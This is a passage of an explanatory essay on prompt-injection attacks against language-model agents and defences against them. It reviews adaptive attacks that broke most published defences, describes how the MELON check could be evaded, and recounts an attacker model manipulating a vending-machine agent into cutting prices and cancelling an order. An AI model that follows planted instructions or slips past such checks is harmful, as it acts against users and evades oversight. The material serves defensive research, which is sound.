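*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest adaptive test, with attacks on 12 published defences. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but most of the defences came from elsewhere. Their automated attacks generate a text, score the result and use the score to generate a better one. One version uses the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Another uses a genetic algorithm to keep the best texts and a language model to rewrite them. The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants.

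The table shows the results for the main defences against injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| StruQ | trains the model on injected examples | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | trains the model on preferred and rejected answers | 96% |
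| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | a separate detector flags hostile text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | a separate detector flags hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | runs the agent a second time with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Attacks from a fixed set had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The detectors failed partly because many of the successful attack texts looked harmless. They presented the attacker's aim as a routine part of the user's task, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary text.

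Knowing how the MELON defence works could help an attacker evade it. MELON replaces the user's request with a request to summarise and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool calls. If it does, this implies that the retrieved text caused them. The attacker could therefore write text that tells the agent to behave differently when asked for a summary.

Adversarial training may still be useful for language models despite these results. Nasr and colleagues point out that the trained defences had learned from attacks that were weak or fixed in advance, an approach that had already failed for image classifiers. Image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the attack was computed inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack computed there. Zhang and colleagues' driving results are consistent with this. GPT-Red's self-play is an attempt at this stronger form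 of training. GPT-Red and Opus 5 both came after Nasr and colleagues' study, so the success rates in that study should not be read as estimates for 2026 models.

They also set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A detector that a determined attacker can evade may still stop careless ones. They warn against comparing the percentages across defences, since the test settings differed.

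### Limiting what a successful attack can do

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice that month, according to Tech Digest, and recommended that organisations concentrate on reducing the impact of attacks. This shifts the aim from preventing the model from obeying attackers to limiting the harm when it does.

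The simplest defense is to give the agent less access. An agent that cannot send email cannot forward anyone's messages, however persuasive the injection. Atlas has a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and Fortune (2025) also describes a "Watch Mode" that keeps the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. Companies using Claude's browser agent can restrict it to approved domains. Less access also makes an agent less useful, since a logged-out agent can look up train times but cannot check the user's bookings. And restricting access can't stop an attack that misuses an action the task requires, such as one that makes an email agent send the wrong message.

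Requiring confirmation lets a person stop an agent's action before it takes effect. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. This protects the user only if they read the request, and someone who approves thirty routine actions a day may approve the thirty-first without reading it. Answering each request also takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

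Anthropic has replaced some of these questions with a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Users can turn the classifier off and approve actions themselves. An automatic check saves time, but it is another model that an attacker can try to fool. Shi and colleagues tested a related check that receives only the user's request and the agent's response, with the untrusted text removed, so the attacker could not address it directly. The classifiers they tried gave only moderate protection.

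One of the most effective defences Shi and colleagues added to Gemini 2.0 was a one-sentence warning, placed after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar case, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 without the warning. With it, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against the older Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5, so the warning gave more protection in this case than the training did. But the warning can block sharing that the user wants, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

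A stricter approach is to design the system to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Shi and colleagues cite CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that treats the language model as an untrusted component. To see how separation can work, suppose a user asks an agent to email Anna the date given in an attached notice. One part of the system sees only this request and fixes the steps, which are to read the notice, find the date and send it to Anna. A second part reads the notice but has no tools and can return only a date. A hostile notice can still supply the wrong date, but it cannot add a recipient or attach a file.

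If the software enforces these rules correctly, the protection does not depend on how cleverly the hostile text is written. It resembles a certificate for an image classifier in this way, but it covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what the agent reads. It works less well for open-ended requests such as "Deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the steps depend on what the emails say. The system can't fix those steps before reading the emails, so it would have to refuse, ask the user or let the emails influence the plan. OpenAI likewise advises users to give agents specific tasks, because broad ones make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

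### How far the comparison with robots and games goes

The main finding from Go also largely holds for language-model agents. The defences used for Gemini 2.5 and Opus 4.5, and most of the 12 published defences, stopped most known attacks but were much less effective against new ones. Practising in simulation also helps attackers in both fields. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an office vending machine run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, offer a newly ordered item worth over $100 at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

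Unlike a Go program, a software agent can be restricted in ways that reduce the harm from a failure, because its owner can decide in advance what it may spend, delete or send. Restricting KataGo's moves can't protect it, because choosing moves is all it does in a game. Robots are an intermediate case, since a speed cap limits the harm from a collision, but a robot that isn't allowed to move can't do its job.

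Injections also usually leave the user's task achievable, because the agent can ignore the planted instruction and carry on, whereas in training with mazes and traffic the adversary can make the task impossible. But ignoring instructions won't help if a page gives false information, such as a wrong price, and the agent has no other source.

However, attacks are harder to score in text than in Go, where the rules determine who won. Someone has to judge whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Nasr and colleagues found that automatic graders can be fooled, so they checked successful attacks by hand.

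It is also less clear whether people or automated methods are better at attacking language models. Against images, simple algorithms find better perturbations than people do. In a selected set of language-model tests, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of an earlier injection contest, compared with 13% for people. Both results may be right, because the tests differed and OpenAI had trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

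A company that trains its own attacker at GPT-Red's scale can probably search for attacks far more widely than most outsiders can. But an outsider needs only one attack that the company missed, and a few thousand queries were enough to find one in the Gemini tests.
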